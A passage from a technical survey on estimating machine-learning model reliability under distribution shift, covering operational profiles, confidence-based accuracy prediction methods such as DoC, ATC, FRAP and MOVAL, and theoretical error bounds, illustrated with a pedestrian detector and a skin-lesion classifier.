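Zhao argues that a language model's reliability varies between users, because they send it different requests. Two people can run the same program and see it fail at different rates if only one often enters the inputs that cause failures. They may also disagree about what counts as a failure, for instance if one accepts a tone in an email that the other would reject. A reliability claim must therefore specify the users, the conditions and the standard of success.

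The detector's 4.9% error rate is an average that may not apply to any single car. If 70% of the frames come from cars that drive by day and in rain, and 30% from cars that drive only at night, the first group has an error rate of 1.9% and the second 12%. The average is useful to the carmaker, which is responsible for the whole fleet, but a night-time delivery company needs its own profile.

Zhao also separates tests that look for faults from tests that estimate reliability. Fault-finding tests favour difficult and suspicious cases, so their failure rate indicates little about ordinary use. The number of faults found is also a poor guide to reliability. In an old study of IBM software that Zhao cites, about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of use. Removing 100 such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes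 a failure every five years would prevent 0.2. Zhao considers benchmarks made of deliberately hard tasks closer to fault-finding. An assessor can still use their results to estimate reliability if they know how often each kind of case occurs in the tests and in actual use, and reweight the results to match actual use.

Zhao's article is a research agenda, and he states that nobody has yet validated the whole approach. But its central claim, that users with different mixes of requests will generally have different failure probabilities if failure rates differ between kinds of request, follows from the formula for failure probability. The reading tests suggest that the size of these differences in practice varies a great deal from model to model.

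### When the tests followed another profile

Systems such as reactor protection software have to be so reliable that testers hope to see no failures at all. Reweighting zero failures gives zero, so the assessor needs an upper limit instead. If N independent tests produce no failure, the largest failure probability still plausible at confidence 1 − α is about

ln(1/α) / N.

If 3,000 tests produce no failures, the upper bound on the probability of failure per demand is 0.10% at 95% confidence. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety systems, allows this calculation on the assumption that test cases have the same distribution as demands in operation.

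Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, work out what remains of the limit when that assumption fails. Let n_i be the number of tests for class i and q_i its unknown failure probability. A clean test record is consistent with any set of failure probabilities for which

Σ_i n_i q_i ≤ ln(1/α).

The worst case concentrates all the failures in the class that has the fewest tests relative to its operating frequency p_i. This gives

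P(failure) ≤ max_i (p_i / n_i) · ln(1/α).

Compared with a matching profile, the limit grows by the largest ratio of operating frequency to test frequency, which is the largest importance weight.

In their example, the rarest of five classes receives 6 of the 3,000 tests, or 0.2%. If its share in operation is 10.2%, the ratio is 51 and the limit rises from 0.10% to 5.1%. The formula is somewhat too cautious when the worst class has very few tests, and an exact calculation gives 4.0%. Adding 300 tests in that class lowers the limit to 0.22%. Adding 300 tests in every class, a 50% increase in testing, keeps the limit at 0.10% as long as no class's share rises by more than 10 points.

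Suppose an improved detector makes no errors on the 1,000 reference frames. At 95% confidence, the upper limit on its error rate would be 0.3% for the training mix and 1.8% for the operating mix, which is six times as high because the largest weight is 6. A test of only 167 frames in the operating proportions, also without errors, would give the same 1.8% limit. It would need all 50 of the night frames but only 33 of the 150 rain frames and 83 of the 800 day frames. The remaining rain and day frames do not lower the limit.

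When the frequencies are uncertain too, an assessor can plan the tests around the highest share of demands each class might have. If no class exceeds 30% of demands, each class needs about 900 tests without a failure to support a 0.1% limit on the failure probability at 95% confidence. A later section covers the more general problem of finding the worst mix of classes within a plausible set.

*Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile* (Bishop, 2002) describes an older method that doesn't require dividing demands into classes. It adjusts the limit according to how much more often each segment of the program's code runs under the new profile. This suits conventional software, where rare inputs reach rarely used code. But an ordinary image network performs the same operations on every frame, so its code segments run equally often by day and by night, and the method would leave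 the limit unchanged.

When demands are divided into classes, the limit holds only if the tests in each class resemble the operating demands in that class. Suppose all 50 clean night frames came from lit streets. If the profile then lists unlit roads as a separate class, with a fifth of operating frames and no tests, the upper limit for the improved detector rises from 1.8% to at least 20%.

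## Predicting accuracy from a model's outputs on unlabelled data

The predictions so far combined error rates from reference data with operating frequencies from samples or expert judgement. Another group of methods uses neither these frequencies nor importance weights. An assessor runs the model on the operating sample and estimates its accuracy from its outputs, usually from its confidence. Because this requires no list of conditions and no density ratio, it is attractive for whole images.

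### Average confidence and difference of confidences

A classifier usually gives each class a probability, and its confidence in an answer is the highest of these. Confidence is calibrated if it matches the frequency of correct answers, so that 80% of the answers with confidence 0.8 are right. As Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, point out, a perfectly calibrated model's average confidence equals its accuracy. The estimate for m operating cases is

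predicted accuracy = (1/m) Σ_j max_k p_k(x'_j),

where p_k(x'_j) is the model's probability for class k on operating case j.

Suppose the pedestrian detector's average confidence matches its accuracy in each condition, at 99% by day, 96% in rain and 88% at night. Its average confidence over the operating sample is 95.1%, which gives the correct error rate of 4.9% without anyone having to sort the frames by condition.

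Average confidence can also respond to changes within a condition. When new cameras raised the detector's night error rate to 20%, reweighting by condition still predicted an overall error rate of 4.9%. If the noisier pictures lower the detector's night confidence to 80%, average confidence gives the true overall rate of 7.3%. But if night confidence stays at 88%, average confidence also predicts 4.9%.

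The calibration has to hold in operation, but neural networks that are well calibrated on reference data often become overconfident on unfamiliar data. They can also already be overconfident on the reference data in a way that is hard to detect. Suppose the detector's average confidence at night is 94%, while its night accuracy is 88% as before. Few reference frames come from the night, so average confidence on the reference data is 98.3%, close to the true accuracy of 98.0%. In operation, the error rate estimated from average confidence is 3.1%, while the true rate is 4.9%.

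Guillory and colleagues proposed a correction called difference of confidences (DoC), which assumes that the model is overconfident by the same amount in both settings:

predicted accuracy = reference accuracy − (average reference confidence − average operating confidence).

The overconfident detector's average confidence falls from 98.3% to 96.9%. DoC adds this 1.4-point drop to the reference error rate and predicts an error rate of 3.4%. This is still too low, because the detector's overconfidence grows from 0.3 points on the reference data to 1.8 points in operation.

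Xie, Odonnat and colleagues (2024), in *MANO*, explain why confidence is related to accuracy. The raw scores that a network turns into probabilities indicate how far a case lies from the boundaries between classes. If those boundaries run through regions with few cases, a large distance is a good sign that the answer is right. A shift can bias the scores, and softmax, the usual conversion to probabilities, magnifies the bias because it is exponential. With two classes, scores of 2 and 0 give a confidence of 88%, and scores of 4 and 0 give 98%. *MANO* sometimes replaces the exponential e^q with 1 + q + q²/2, which gives 83% and 93% for the same scores. *MANO* outputs a score that should rise with accuracy, so converting it into an error rate requires further data.

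### Counting cases below a cut-off

Average thresholded confidence (ATC) counts the cases whose confidence is below a cut-off t. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, choose t so that the share of reference cases below it equals the reference error rate. The predicted operating error rate is the share of operating cases below the same t.

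For example, a hypothetical skin-lesion classifier gets 80 of 1,000 reference images wrong, an error rate of 8%. The assessor sets the cut-off at 0.70 because 80 of the reference images have confidence below that value. If 200 of 1,000 operating images have confidence below 0.70, the predicted error rate is 20%.

The images below the cut-off don't have to be the ones the classifier gets wrong. Perhaps 50 of the 80 reference images below it are wrong and 30 are right, and another 30 mistakes lie above it. In any sample,

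errors − cases below t = wrong cases above t − right cases below t.

The method makes this difference zero on the reference data and assumes that it stays zero in operation. In the operating sample, it would be zero if the model misclassified 125 of the 200 images below the cut-off, classified the other 75 correctly, and misclassified 75 images above the cut-off.

Additional confident mistakes make the predicted error rate too low. Suppose another 100 of the images above the cut-off show a type of lesion that was absent from the training data, and the classifier labels them all as ordinary moles with 95% confidence. The true error rate is now 30%, but the predicted rate is still 20%. The classifier's confidence doesn't distinguish these mistakes from correct labels, so a larger operating sample would not reveal them.

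Garg and colleagues prove that the cut-off still predicts accuracy after a shift in a simple case, where a linear classifier uses one reliable feature and one that only tends to go with the label. For example, the classifier might recognise cows partly by their shape and partly by the grass in the background. All the images it gets wrong, and all those below the cut-off, then have misleading backgrounds that point to the wrong class. Among images with misleading backgrounds, the share below the cut-off equals the share the classifier gets wrong. If these images grow from 10% to 40% of the sample, the overall share below the cut-off and the error rate both quadruple, so the prediction stays right. Garg and colleagues also show that the method may overestimate accuracy if the range of the reliable feature narrows in operation.

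A variant replaces confidence with negative entropy, which also depends on how the model spreads the remaining probability over the other classes. With two classes, both scores rank the cases in the same order and give the same predicted accuracy.

### Disagreement between separately trained models

Nakkiran and Bansal reported in 2020 that if two networks train on separate samples from one distribution, the share of new cases on which they disagree nearly equals their error rate. *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (2021) extended this to networks that train on the same data and differ only in the randomness of training. The estimate is

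predicted error = (1/m) Σ_j 1[ f(x'_j) ≠ f'(x'_j) ],

where f and f' are the two networks.

The paper derives the result from a form of calibration that applies to all possible training runs together. Suppose that 90% of training runs predict "pedestrian" for each frame in a group, and that 90% of those frames do contain a pedestrian. A randomly chosen run is then wrong with probability 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 18%, and two randomly chosen runs disagree with the same probability.

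The estimate misses mistakes that both networks make. With two possible answers, the networks disagree only when exactly one of them is wrong. Their disagreement rate therefore equals the error rate only if they share half of their mistakes. Networks trained on the same lit streets could easily share more than half of their mistakes on unlit country roads. If the detector's night error rate rises from 12% to 20% and the second network makes all the same extra mistakes, the estimated overall error rate stays at 4.9%, while the true rate is 7.3%.

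Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, found that the calibration of a group of networks can deteriorate as their disagreement increases. The method can therefore become less reliable as the predicted error grows, and checking the calibration on new data requires labels. The method also requires training a second network, which an outside assessor usually can't do.

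### Accuracy and agreement on a line

When researchers test many models on the same two datasets, the models that do better on one usually do better on the other. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found that this relation is often close to linear once one rescales the accuracies:

Φ⁻¹(A_op) = a · Φ⁻¹(A_ref) + b.

Here A_ref and A_op are a model's accuracies on reference and operating data, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. The relation held across different architectures, training-set sizes and training times. But estimating the slope a and the intercept b requires evaluating at least some models on labelled operating data.

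Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, measured how often each pair of networks gave the same answer on the reference data and on the operating data. Where the networks' accuracies on the two datasets lay on a line, the agreement rates did too, with almost the same slope and intercept. An assessor can therefore fit the line to agreement rates, which need no labels, and use it to predict the tested model's operating accuracy from its reference accuracy.

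On CIFAR-10 photographs with artificial fog, for instance, the agreement line had a slope of 0.870 and an intercept of −0.239. For a network with 92% reference accuracy, it predicts 83.7% accuracy in fog, while the line fitted to the true accuracies gives 82.7%. The two lines differ more on CIFAR-10.2, a later collection of similar photographs. For the same network, the agreement line gives 83.0% there and the accuracy line gives 78.6%. Baek and colleagues report that where the relation held, their algorithm's average error was at most 2 points.

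Wide scatter around the agreement line is also a sign that the accuracy line may fit poorly. On Camelyon17, images of tissue from different hospitals, the accuracy line explained only 26% of the variation in operating accuracy, and the agreement line fitted equally badly. On iWildCam, photographs from wildlife cameras, the figures were 74% for accuracy and 42% for agreement, although Miller and colleagues had counted this dataset among the strong cases. The two lines matched only for neural networks. For random forests and several other kinds of model, the agreement line had a different slope or intercept.

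The relation is sometimes reversed. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) describes networks trained on handwritten digits whose colour usually indicated the digit, with some of the labels wrong. When the networks fitted every training label, including the wrong ones, those with higher reference accuracy did worse on test data in which colour was less informative. The usual relation returned when the labels were correct or training stopped early. The paper reports the same reversal on satellite photographs from fMoW, a dataset on which Baek and colleagues found an almost perfect rising line.

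Even a strong relation can fail for an unusual model. The two detectors in the first section both have a reference error rate of 2.0%, so any line would predict the same operating error rate for both, but their true operating error rates are 4.9% and 2.8%.

### Predictors learned from other shifts

With labelled data from several earlier shifts, an assessor can learn how a measure of shift relates to accuracy. *Learning to Evaluate* (2026) describes the usual procedure. For each labelled dataset, the assessor computes a shift descriptor, such as the change in average confidence since training, and pairs it with the model's true accuracy. A regression fitted to these pairs then predicts accuracy from the descriptor of a new, unlabelled dataset. The paper's own method trains the predictor on many models at once, so that a few adaptation steps can fit it to a new model.

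The overconfident detector's average confidence fell by 1.4 points while its error rate rose by 2.9. Suppose the carmaker has labelled data from other countries and finds that error rises by about 2.1 points for each point of confidence lost. Applying this factor to the new sample gives the correct error rate of 4.9%, whereas plain DoC gives 3.4%. If confidence fell because of dirty lenses instead of darkness, the factor could be quite different.

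Labelled shifts are scarce, so developers often simulate them, for example by blurring images. Guillory and colleagues fitted regressions on simulated shifts to predict accuracy from several descriptors of the shift. On other simulated shifts, the best predictions from difference of confidences (DoC) and from Fréchet distance, which compares the network's internal features on two datasets, were each off by 3.9 points on average. On natural shifts, only descriptors based on the model's own probabilities gave better predictions than average confidence without any regression, while Fréchet distance and the other standard distances did no better.

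Garg and colleagues found a similar problem with new subtypes of familiar classes. On Living-17, a dataset of animal photographs, a regression fitted to shifts within the original subtypes reduced DoC's average error on new subtypes from 24.4 to 13.3 points. ATC's average error was 10.2 points without regression.

### Why no method works for every shift

Two situations can give the assessor the same data but have different error rates. Suppose 10% of the detector's operating frames show someone on an electric scooter and nobody on foot, and the detector reports no pedestrian in any of them. These answers are all right if the operator doesn't count scooter riders as pedestrians, and all wrong if it does. The reference data, the operating images and the detector's outputs are the same in both cases, so any method that uses only these makes the same prediction in both. The true error rates differ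 by 10 percentage points, so that prediction must be wrong by at least 5 points in one of them.

Garg and colleagues consider an assessor who knows the full distributions of the training data and the operating inputs. They state that the assessor can determine an arbitrary classifier's operating accuracy if and only if the assessor can determine P_op(y|x). This is because, if two different labelling rules both fit everything the assessor knows, some classifier will be more accurate under one than under the other. Estimating accuracy for arbitrary classifiers is therefore as hard as finding the best possible classifier for the operating data.

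An assumption about the shift can make it possible to predict accuracy from unlabelled data, but only if the assumption is correct, as the spam filter's two predicted error rates showed. Garg and colleagues prove that in an example with two overlapping normal distributions, covariate shift and label shift give different error rates for every classifier, so a method that is right under one assumption is wrong under the other. According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), methods for estimating performance commonly assume that P(y|x) is unchanged.

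That assumption would rule out the second scooter operator, provided scooter riders also appeared in training. But most of the methods in this section also rely on an assumption about how the model behaves.

| Method | The prediction is right if |
|---|---|
| Average confidence | average confidence equals accuracy in operation |
| Difference of confidences | the model is overconfident by the same amount in both settings |
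| Thresholding | wrong answers above the cut-off and right answers below it are equally common in operation |
| Disagreement | the possible training runs, taken together, are calibrated in operation |
| Agreement on the line | accuracy and agreement follow the same line, and the tested model lies on it |
| Learned predictor | the descriptor relates to accuracy as it did in the earlier shifts |

### The first comparisons

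In 2021, Guillory and colleagues compared predicted with true accuracy for 12 kinds of image classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They tested natural shifts, including video frames, sketches and artistic renditions. Assuming that accuracy had not changed gave an average error of 23 percentage points. The average error was 9.2 points for average confidence, 7.2 for DoC and 5.0 for DoC with a regression. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen to defeat such classifiers, the error was 48 points for average confidence and 39 for DoC with a regression.

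A year later, Garg and colleagues reported that thresholding was usually two to four times as accurate as earlier methods. On natural shifts from ImageNet, the entropy version was off by 0.8 points, compared with 5.8 for DoC and 6.2 for disagreement. On new subtypes, its average error rose from 4.2 to 11.4 points on Living-17 and from 10.3 to 18.3 on a similar dataset of objects.

### FRAP and the opinion of a second model

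A model with wider training may help detect mistakes that the tested model makes with confidence. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data, for this purpose. Its method, FRAP, works with CLIP or SigLIP, which measure how well an image matches a written class name.

These similarity scores give almost equal probabilities to all classes, so FRAP first rescales them to resemble the tested model's probabilities as closely as possible on the operating sample. It then averages the two models' probabilities for each image, giving more weight to the more confident model. The image's score is

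s(x) = Σ_k p_k(x) p*_k(x),

where p is the tested model's distribution over the classes and p* is the weighted average. Finally, FRAP sets a cut-off on the reference data and counts the operating images below it, as in thresholding.

Suppose the tested model gives each of two pictures a 90% probability of being a cat and 10% of being a dog. If CLIP, after rescaling, gives 80% to "cat" for the first picture, its score is 0.78. If CLIP gives 80% to "dog" for the second, its score is 0.56. A cut-off of 0.7 would count the tested model's prediction for the second picture as a mistake, although the model was equally confident about both. FRAP cannot detect mistakes that both models make with confidence.

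Li, Zhao and colleagues compared FRAP with nine earlier estimators on 18 groups of shifts in image classification, using several architectures and networks saved at different stages of training. The table gives the average error in percentage points for some of the estimators. COTT compares the model's outputs with the class frequencies in the training data and then applies a cut-off.

| Method | All 18 groups | CIFAR-10, natural shifts | ImageNet, natural shifts | Living-17, new subtypes | MNIST |
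|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 12.3 | 11.5 | 5.8 | 22.1 | 2.0 |
| DoC | 12.7 | 11.5 | 6.3 | 22.4 | 2.0 |
| Disagreement | 14.9 | 7.0 | 6.3 | 18.4 | 25.1 |
| Thresholding (confidence) | 8.5 | 12.0 | 2.5 | 11.1 | 10.3 |
| COTT | 6.7 | 12.0 | 1.9 | 7.8 | 13.8 |
| FRAP with CLIP | 6.5 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 5.4 | 12.4 |

FRAP's lead over COTT comes from the four groups based on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On the other 14 groups, COTT's average error is 5.2 points and FRAP's is 6.9. Both methods do well on new subtypes, where confident mistakes are a particular problem, and COTT beats FRAP on two of the four datasets of this kind.

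On the MNIST digits, FRAP was off by 12.4 points and average confidence by 2.0. In the 2022 comparison by Garg and colleagues, average confidence did worse than thresholding on shifts from MNIST, with an error of 14.8 points against 2.4. The two teams used different networks, and only the later team is known to have included networks from several stages of training. A method's rank on one benchmark is therefore a poor guide even to its rank on the same digits with another network.

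Further tests show where FRAP's accuracy comes from. Treating CLIP's answers as the true labels gave an average error of 10.3 points, so these alone are not enough. Replacing the foundation model with random probabilities gave an error of 8.1 points, slightly better than ordinary thresholding. Most of FRAP's improvement over thresholding therefore depends on an informative second model. SigLIP with a fixed scale gave the lowest average error, 5.7 points. Adaptive rescaling raised SigLIP's error to 7.3 points but made almost no difference with CLIP.

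An average prediction error of 6.5 points would be too large for the pedestrian detector, whose error rate rises by only 2.9 points. The benchmarks include much larger losses of accuracy, and the prediction errors on some groups were only 2 or 3 points, but a carmaker could not assume that its own case would be as easy to predict.

COTT's use of the training class frequencies can make it overestimate errors when those frequencies change. Suppose a perfect diagnostic test is developed on a population where 10% of people have the disease, then used on one where 30% have it. Comparing the test's results with the old frequencies would attribute the extra 20 percentage points to errors. Using the training frequencies helps when the model's predictions shift but the class frequencies do not. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments*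 (2026) tested a related method on radar detectors. As the distribution of predicted labels shifted, the method's estimates of the error rate changed less than those from average confidence, and most were within 10 percentage points of the true rate.

### MOVAL and separate corrections for each class

Correcting overconfidence for all classes together can leave a large gap between confidence and accuracy in individual classes. Suppose the skin-lesion classifier labels 900 reference images as moles, with 97% confidence and 95% accuracy, and 100 as melanomas, with 62% confidence and 80% accuracy. Average confidence and accuracy are both 93.5%, so the classifier appears to need no correction. In a specialist clinic, it labels 600 images as moles and 400 as melanomas, with the same confidence and accuracy for each label. Its average confidence is now 83%, which underestimates its accuracy of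 89%.

*Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) presents MOVAL, which fits a separate correction for each predicted class. The correction can rescale the probabilities, subtract a difference as in DoC, or apply a cut-off. In the clinic example, subtracting 2 points from confidence in moles and adding 18 to confidence in melanomas gives the correct 89%. MOVAL can also use the corrected probabilities to estimate other measures, such as sensitivity and precision (the share of positive results that are correct).

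The classification tests covered 197 shifts, of which 190 were artificial corruptions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images. The CIFAR training sets had 100 times as many examples of the most common class as of the rarest. The other seven shifts were collections of skin-lesion images, gathered separately from the training images. Class-specific cut-offs reduced the average error in predicted accuracy from 4.4 to 3.5 points. When the probabilities were also rescaled, they reduced it from 4.5 to 2.9. The error for DoC fell only slightly, from 10.4 to 9.8.

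MOVAL's full version averages the corrected probabilities from three methods. Its accuracy estimates were off by 3.1 points, compared with 4.9 for the best existing method. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues chose different sets of three methods for different tasks and measures, and an assessor with a new task would have no operating labels to guide that choice. The single class-specific cut-off with rescaling estimated accuracy slightly better than the full version, and its result is easier to interpret.

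Other measures were much harder to predict. The full version's average error was 15.8 points for sensitivity and 24.1 for precision, against 19.4 and 27.3 for the best existing methods. A precision estimate that is off by 24 points on average is of little use to a clinic deciding how many patients to refer for biopsy. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues advise treating precision estimates as a rough guide when class frequencies change or positive cases are very rare, and confirming them with some labelled cases.

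MOVAL did better on medical scans, where a model marks the outline of an organ or a lesion and is scored by F1, which measures the overlap between the marked and the true region. On heart scans from several hospitals, with artificial changes added, the average error in estimating F1 fell from 7.1 to 3.4 points. On three-dimensional scans of the brain and prostate, it fell from 16.1 to 7.7 points. For sensitivity on the heart scans, MOVAL and the best existing method both had average errors of about 3.1 points.

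Separate corrections for each predicted class handle a change in how often the model predicts each one, provided its accuracy when it predicts a given class stays the same. A real change in class frequencies usually alters that accuracy, as it did for the diagnostic test's positive results. When Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues tested the CIFAR-10 classifier on just its two rarest classes, class-specific corrections reduced the average error only from 27.0 to 21.7 points.

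Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues designed MOVAL for changes in how images are acquired, such as a new scanner or protocol. They advise users to check that the labelling rules and the patient population have not changed. The method applies corrections from the reference data to operating data without adjustment, which they call "an assumption, not a guarantee". For more severe shifts, they recommend checking the corrections on a small labelled sample of operating data.

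## Bounding the error when the operating distribution is only partly known

Most of the methods so far predict a single error rate, sometimes with a margin for sampling error. An assessor who knows too little to make such a prediction may still be able to guarantee that the error rate lies within some range. The guarantee requires a limit that the assessor can justify, such as a limit on how far the operating distribution is from the training distribution or on how much of the driving happens at night.

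### The total-variation bound

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one set of cases. For a list of conditions,

TV = ½ Σ_c | P_op(c) − P_tr(c) |.

For the pedestrian detector, the share of day frames falls by 30 points while rain rises by 5 and night by 25, so the distance is 0.30.

If the average loss e_c in each condition stays the same, the change in risk is

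R_op − R_tr = Σ_c [ P_op(c) − P_tr(c) ] e_c.

For a loss between 0 and 1, this sum is largest if the model always fails in the conditions that have become more common and never fails in the others. The sum then equals TV, so

R_op ≤ R_tr + TV.

For the detector, the limit is 2.0% + 30% = 32%, compared with a true error rate of 4.9%.

The bound is loose because it does not depend on where the detector fails. It covers even a detector that gets every rain and night frame wrong, although that detector would have had an error rate of 20% on the training mix. Among detectors with a 2.0% error rate on that mix, the worst in operation would make all its errors at night. It would fail on 40% of night frames, and its operating error rate would be 12%, the training error rate times the largest importance weight. An assessor who also knows that the error rate in every condition lies between 1% and 12%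 can multiply the distance by the 11-point difference. The error rate then rises by at most 3.3 points, to 5.3%.

When the distance compares only inputs, the bound also requires that P(y|x) and the model's error rate for each kind of input stay the same. If the detector's night error rate rises from 12% to 20% and nothing else changes, the distance between the two mixes is zero and the bound is 2.0%, but the true error rate is 2.4%. A distance between the joint distributions of inputs and labels would include this change, but measuring it requires labels from operation.

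*A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) accounts for a change in the labelling rule by adding the average difference between the training and operating rules to the bound. The bound also adds twice the total variation distance, so the detector's error bound is 62% even if the rule doesn't change. *Lecture 2* (Tian, 2024) states a version that adds the distance only once.

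For whole images, total variation is rarely useful. Ben-David and colleagues point out that nobody can estimate it accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions. It is also likely to be large. If the best possible classifier can tell operating frames from an equal number of training frames with 99% accuracy, the total variation is 0.98 and the error bound is close to 100%.

### Divergence within a model class, and the joint error

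Ben-David and colleagues' main bound uses a smaller distance, which considers only sets of inputs on which two models from a chosen class H disagree:

d = 2 max_{h,h′ in H} | Pr_op[h(X) ≠ h′(X)] − Pr_tr[h(X) ≠ h′(X)] |.

They call this the HΔH-divergence. For a model f in the class, and leaving out sampling error,

R_op(f) ≤ R_tr(f) + ½ d + λ, where λ = min_{h in H} [ R_tr(h) + R_op(h) ].

The first term is the training error rate. The second measures how much disagreement between models can change from training to operation. The joint error λ is the lowest combined error that a single model can achieve on both distributions.

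The proof compares f with that best joint model, h\*. In operation, f can be wrong only where h\* is wrong or the two disagree. The rate at which they disagree is at most ½d higher in operation than in training. In training, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Combining these limits gives the bound.

If no two models in the detector's class disagree on more than 40% of the frames in any condition, the divergence term is at most 0.30 × 40 = 12 points. If the best joint model also has an error rate of 1% in training and 2.5% in operation, λ is 3.5 points and the limit is 17.5%.

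Estimating the divergence from samples adds another term to the bound, which grows with the flexibility of the model class. Ben-David and colleagues illustrated their theory with linear classifiers that used 1,600 word features to classify product reviews, with 5,000 to 6,000 unlabelled reviews per product category. With 5,000 reviews from each of two categories, the sampling term at 95% confidence would be about 9.7, although an error rate cannot exceed 1. With a million from each, it would still be 0.86. Ben-David and colleagues say their samples were much too small for the bound to give meaningful numbers.

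Instead, they trained a classifier to separate the two categories and used its accuracy as an approximate distance. More distant categories led to higher error rates. But this method can't guarantee a bound on the error, because that requires an upper limit on the divergence and the method gives only a lower limit.

The joint error, λ, is harder to deal with because it cannot be estimated from unlabelled data. In the scooter example from the previous section, suppose that riders appear in 2% of training frames and 10% of operating frames, and that these frames look alike in both. Suppose also that only the new operator counts riders as pedestrians. A model that reports riders as pedestrians is then wrong on 2% of training frames, and a model that ignores them is wrong on 10% of operating frames, so λ is at least 2 percentage points. If the new operator had kept the old labelling rule, λ could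 be zero. Ben-David and colleagues treated λ as negligible for the reviews, and noted that anyone with enough operating labels to estimate it would not need to adapt a model from elsewhere.

Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, confirms that λ is unavoidable in the worst case but makes the rest of the bound tighter. For a fixed model f,

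R_op(f) ≤ max_{h in H} { Pr_op[f(X) ≠ h(X)] − R_tr(h) } + λ.

Every term except λ can be estimated from labelled reference data and unlabelled operating data. Suppose the rival model that matters most disagrees with the detector on 12% of operating frames and 2% of training frames, and is wrong on 3% of training frames. The new bound is 12 − 3 = 9%, plus λ. An older bound adds the detector's training error, here 2%, to the change in disagreement, which gives 2 + (12 − 2) = 12%, plus λ. Stavropoulos warns that reweighting the training data to reduce the measured divergence can increase λ by any amount without any sign in the unlabelled data.

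Breitholtz and Johansson (2023) surveyed 25 such bounds in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*. In 22, at least one term could not be estimated without operating labels, and none of the original papers had computed the whole bound. Breitholtz and Johansson then computed four bounds on digit images and chest X-rays, using mixtures that guaranteed covariate shift and overlap. At first, all four exceeded 100% error, mainly because they had to allow for the network being chosen from very many.

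To reduce that allowance, they trained each network briefly on part of the data, measured only how far further training moved it, and evaluated the bound on the rest of the data. Some of the bounds then became informative. The tightest one that needed no operating labels used importance weighting, though Breitholtz and Johansson assumed the weights were exactly right. An assessor who tests one fixed model on fresh reference data needs no allowance for choosing among networks, which is why the weighted bound in the section on reweighting could give 18.0% for the detector from only 1,000 frames.

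### Wasserstein distance and smooth losses

Total variation treats any two different inputs as completely different. The Wasserstein distance W takes account of how far apart they are. It is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. If the expected loss changes by at most L per unit of distance, then

R_op ≤ R_tr + L · W.

Suppose the carmaker describes each frame only by its brightness, on a scale from 0 to 100, and would have to change the training frames' brightness by 20 units on average to match the operating distribution. If the detector's expected error rate changes by at most 0.2 percentage points per unit of brightness, it rises by at most 4 points, to no more than 6.0%.

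A valid L is hard to find. For a single image, the loss jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as the answer becomes wrong, so no finite L works for classification error when the label is fixed. With a smooth loss, the bound applies to that loss rather than to classification error. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025) proves a bound using the fact that only a limited share of probability can move far. If the model's answer and the correct label both stay the same within distance r of every training case, the error rate rises by at most W/r. This condition is hard to meet near the boundary between two classes.

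*Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) derives a bound by assuming covariate shift, a loss that changes smoothly with the model's output, and an output that changes smoothly with the input. For common kinds of network, software can calculate an upper limit on how fast the output changes. *Knowledgeable Language Models as Black-Box Optimizers for Personalized Medicine* (2025) uses a similar bound but describes finding the constants for the whole input space as infeasible in practice. If the limit is too high, the guarantee still holds but is looser. If the carmaker could prove only that the error rate changes by at most 2 points per unit of brightness, the bound would rise from 6% to 42%.

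Smoothness doesn't rule out concept shift. *Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift* (2025) includes a separate term for concept shift in its bound on how often a set of suggested answers contains the correct one. Like λ, this term can't be estimated without knowledge of the operating labels.

### Disagreement discrepancy

A guarantee for one detector doesn't need to cover every pair of models in its class. *Estimating Generalization under Distribution Shifts via Domain-Invariant Representations* (Chuang, Torralba and Jegelka, 2020) bounds a model's operating error by its largest disagreement with any of a set of "check" models, plus the error of the best check model. Adding check models can only lower the second term, but it can raise the first.

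Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, instead train one rival model, the critic. The critic tries to agree with the tested model on reference data and disagree with it on operating data. For a model f and critic h, the disagreement discrepancy is

Δ(f, h) = Pr_op[f(X) ≠ h(X)] − Pr_tr[f(X) ≠ h(X)].

If h were the true labelling rule, and the same in both settings, this would be exactly the rise in f's error rate. The rule is unknown, so Rosenfeld and Garg assume that their critic's discrepancy is at least as large as that of the true rule. With n reference cases and m operating cases, the bound at confidence 1 − δ is

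R_op(f) ≤ measured reference error + measured Δ(f, h) + √( (n + 4m) log(1/δ) / (2nm) ).

Suppose a critic disagrees with the detector on 1% of 1,000 reference frames and 9% of 400 operating frames. The discrepancy is 8 points, so the limit would be 10% without sampling error. At 95% confidence, the last term adds 9.9 points, raising the limit to 19.9%.

Rosenfeld and Garg argue that a simple critic is usually pessimistic enough, because nobody chooses the true labels to make the model look as bad as possible. They restrict critics to linear functions of the network's internal features or of its raw scores for each class. The assumption that these critics are pessimistic enough is more doubtful for networks trained to hide the differences between training and operating data, because critics rely on those differences.

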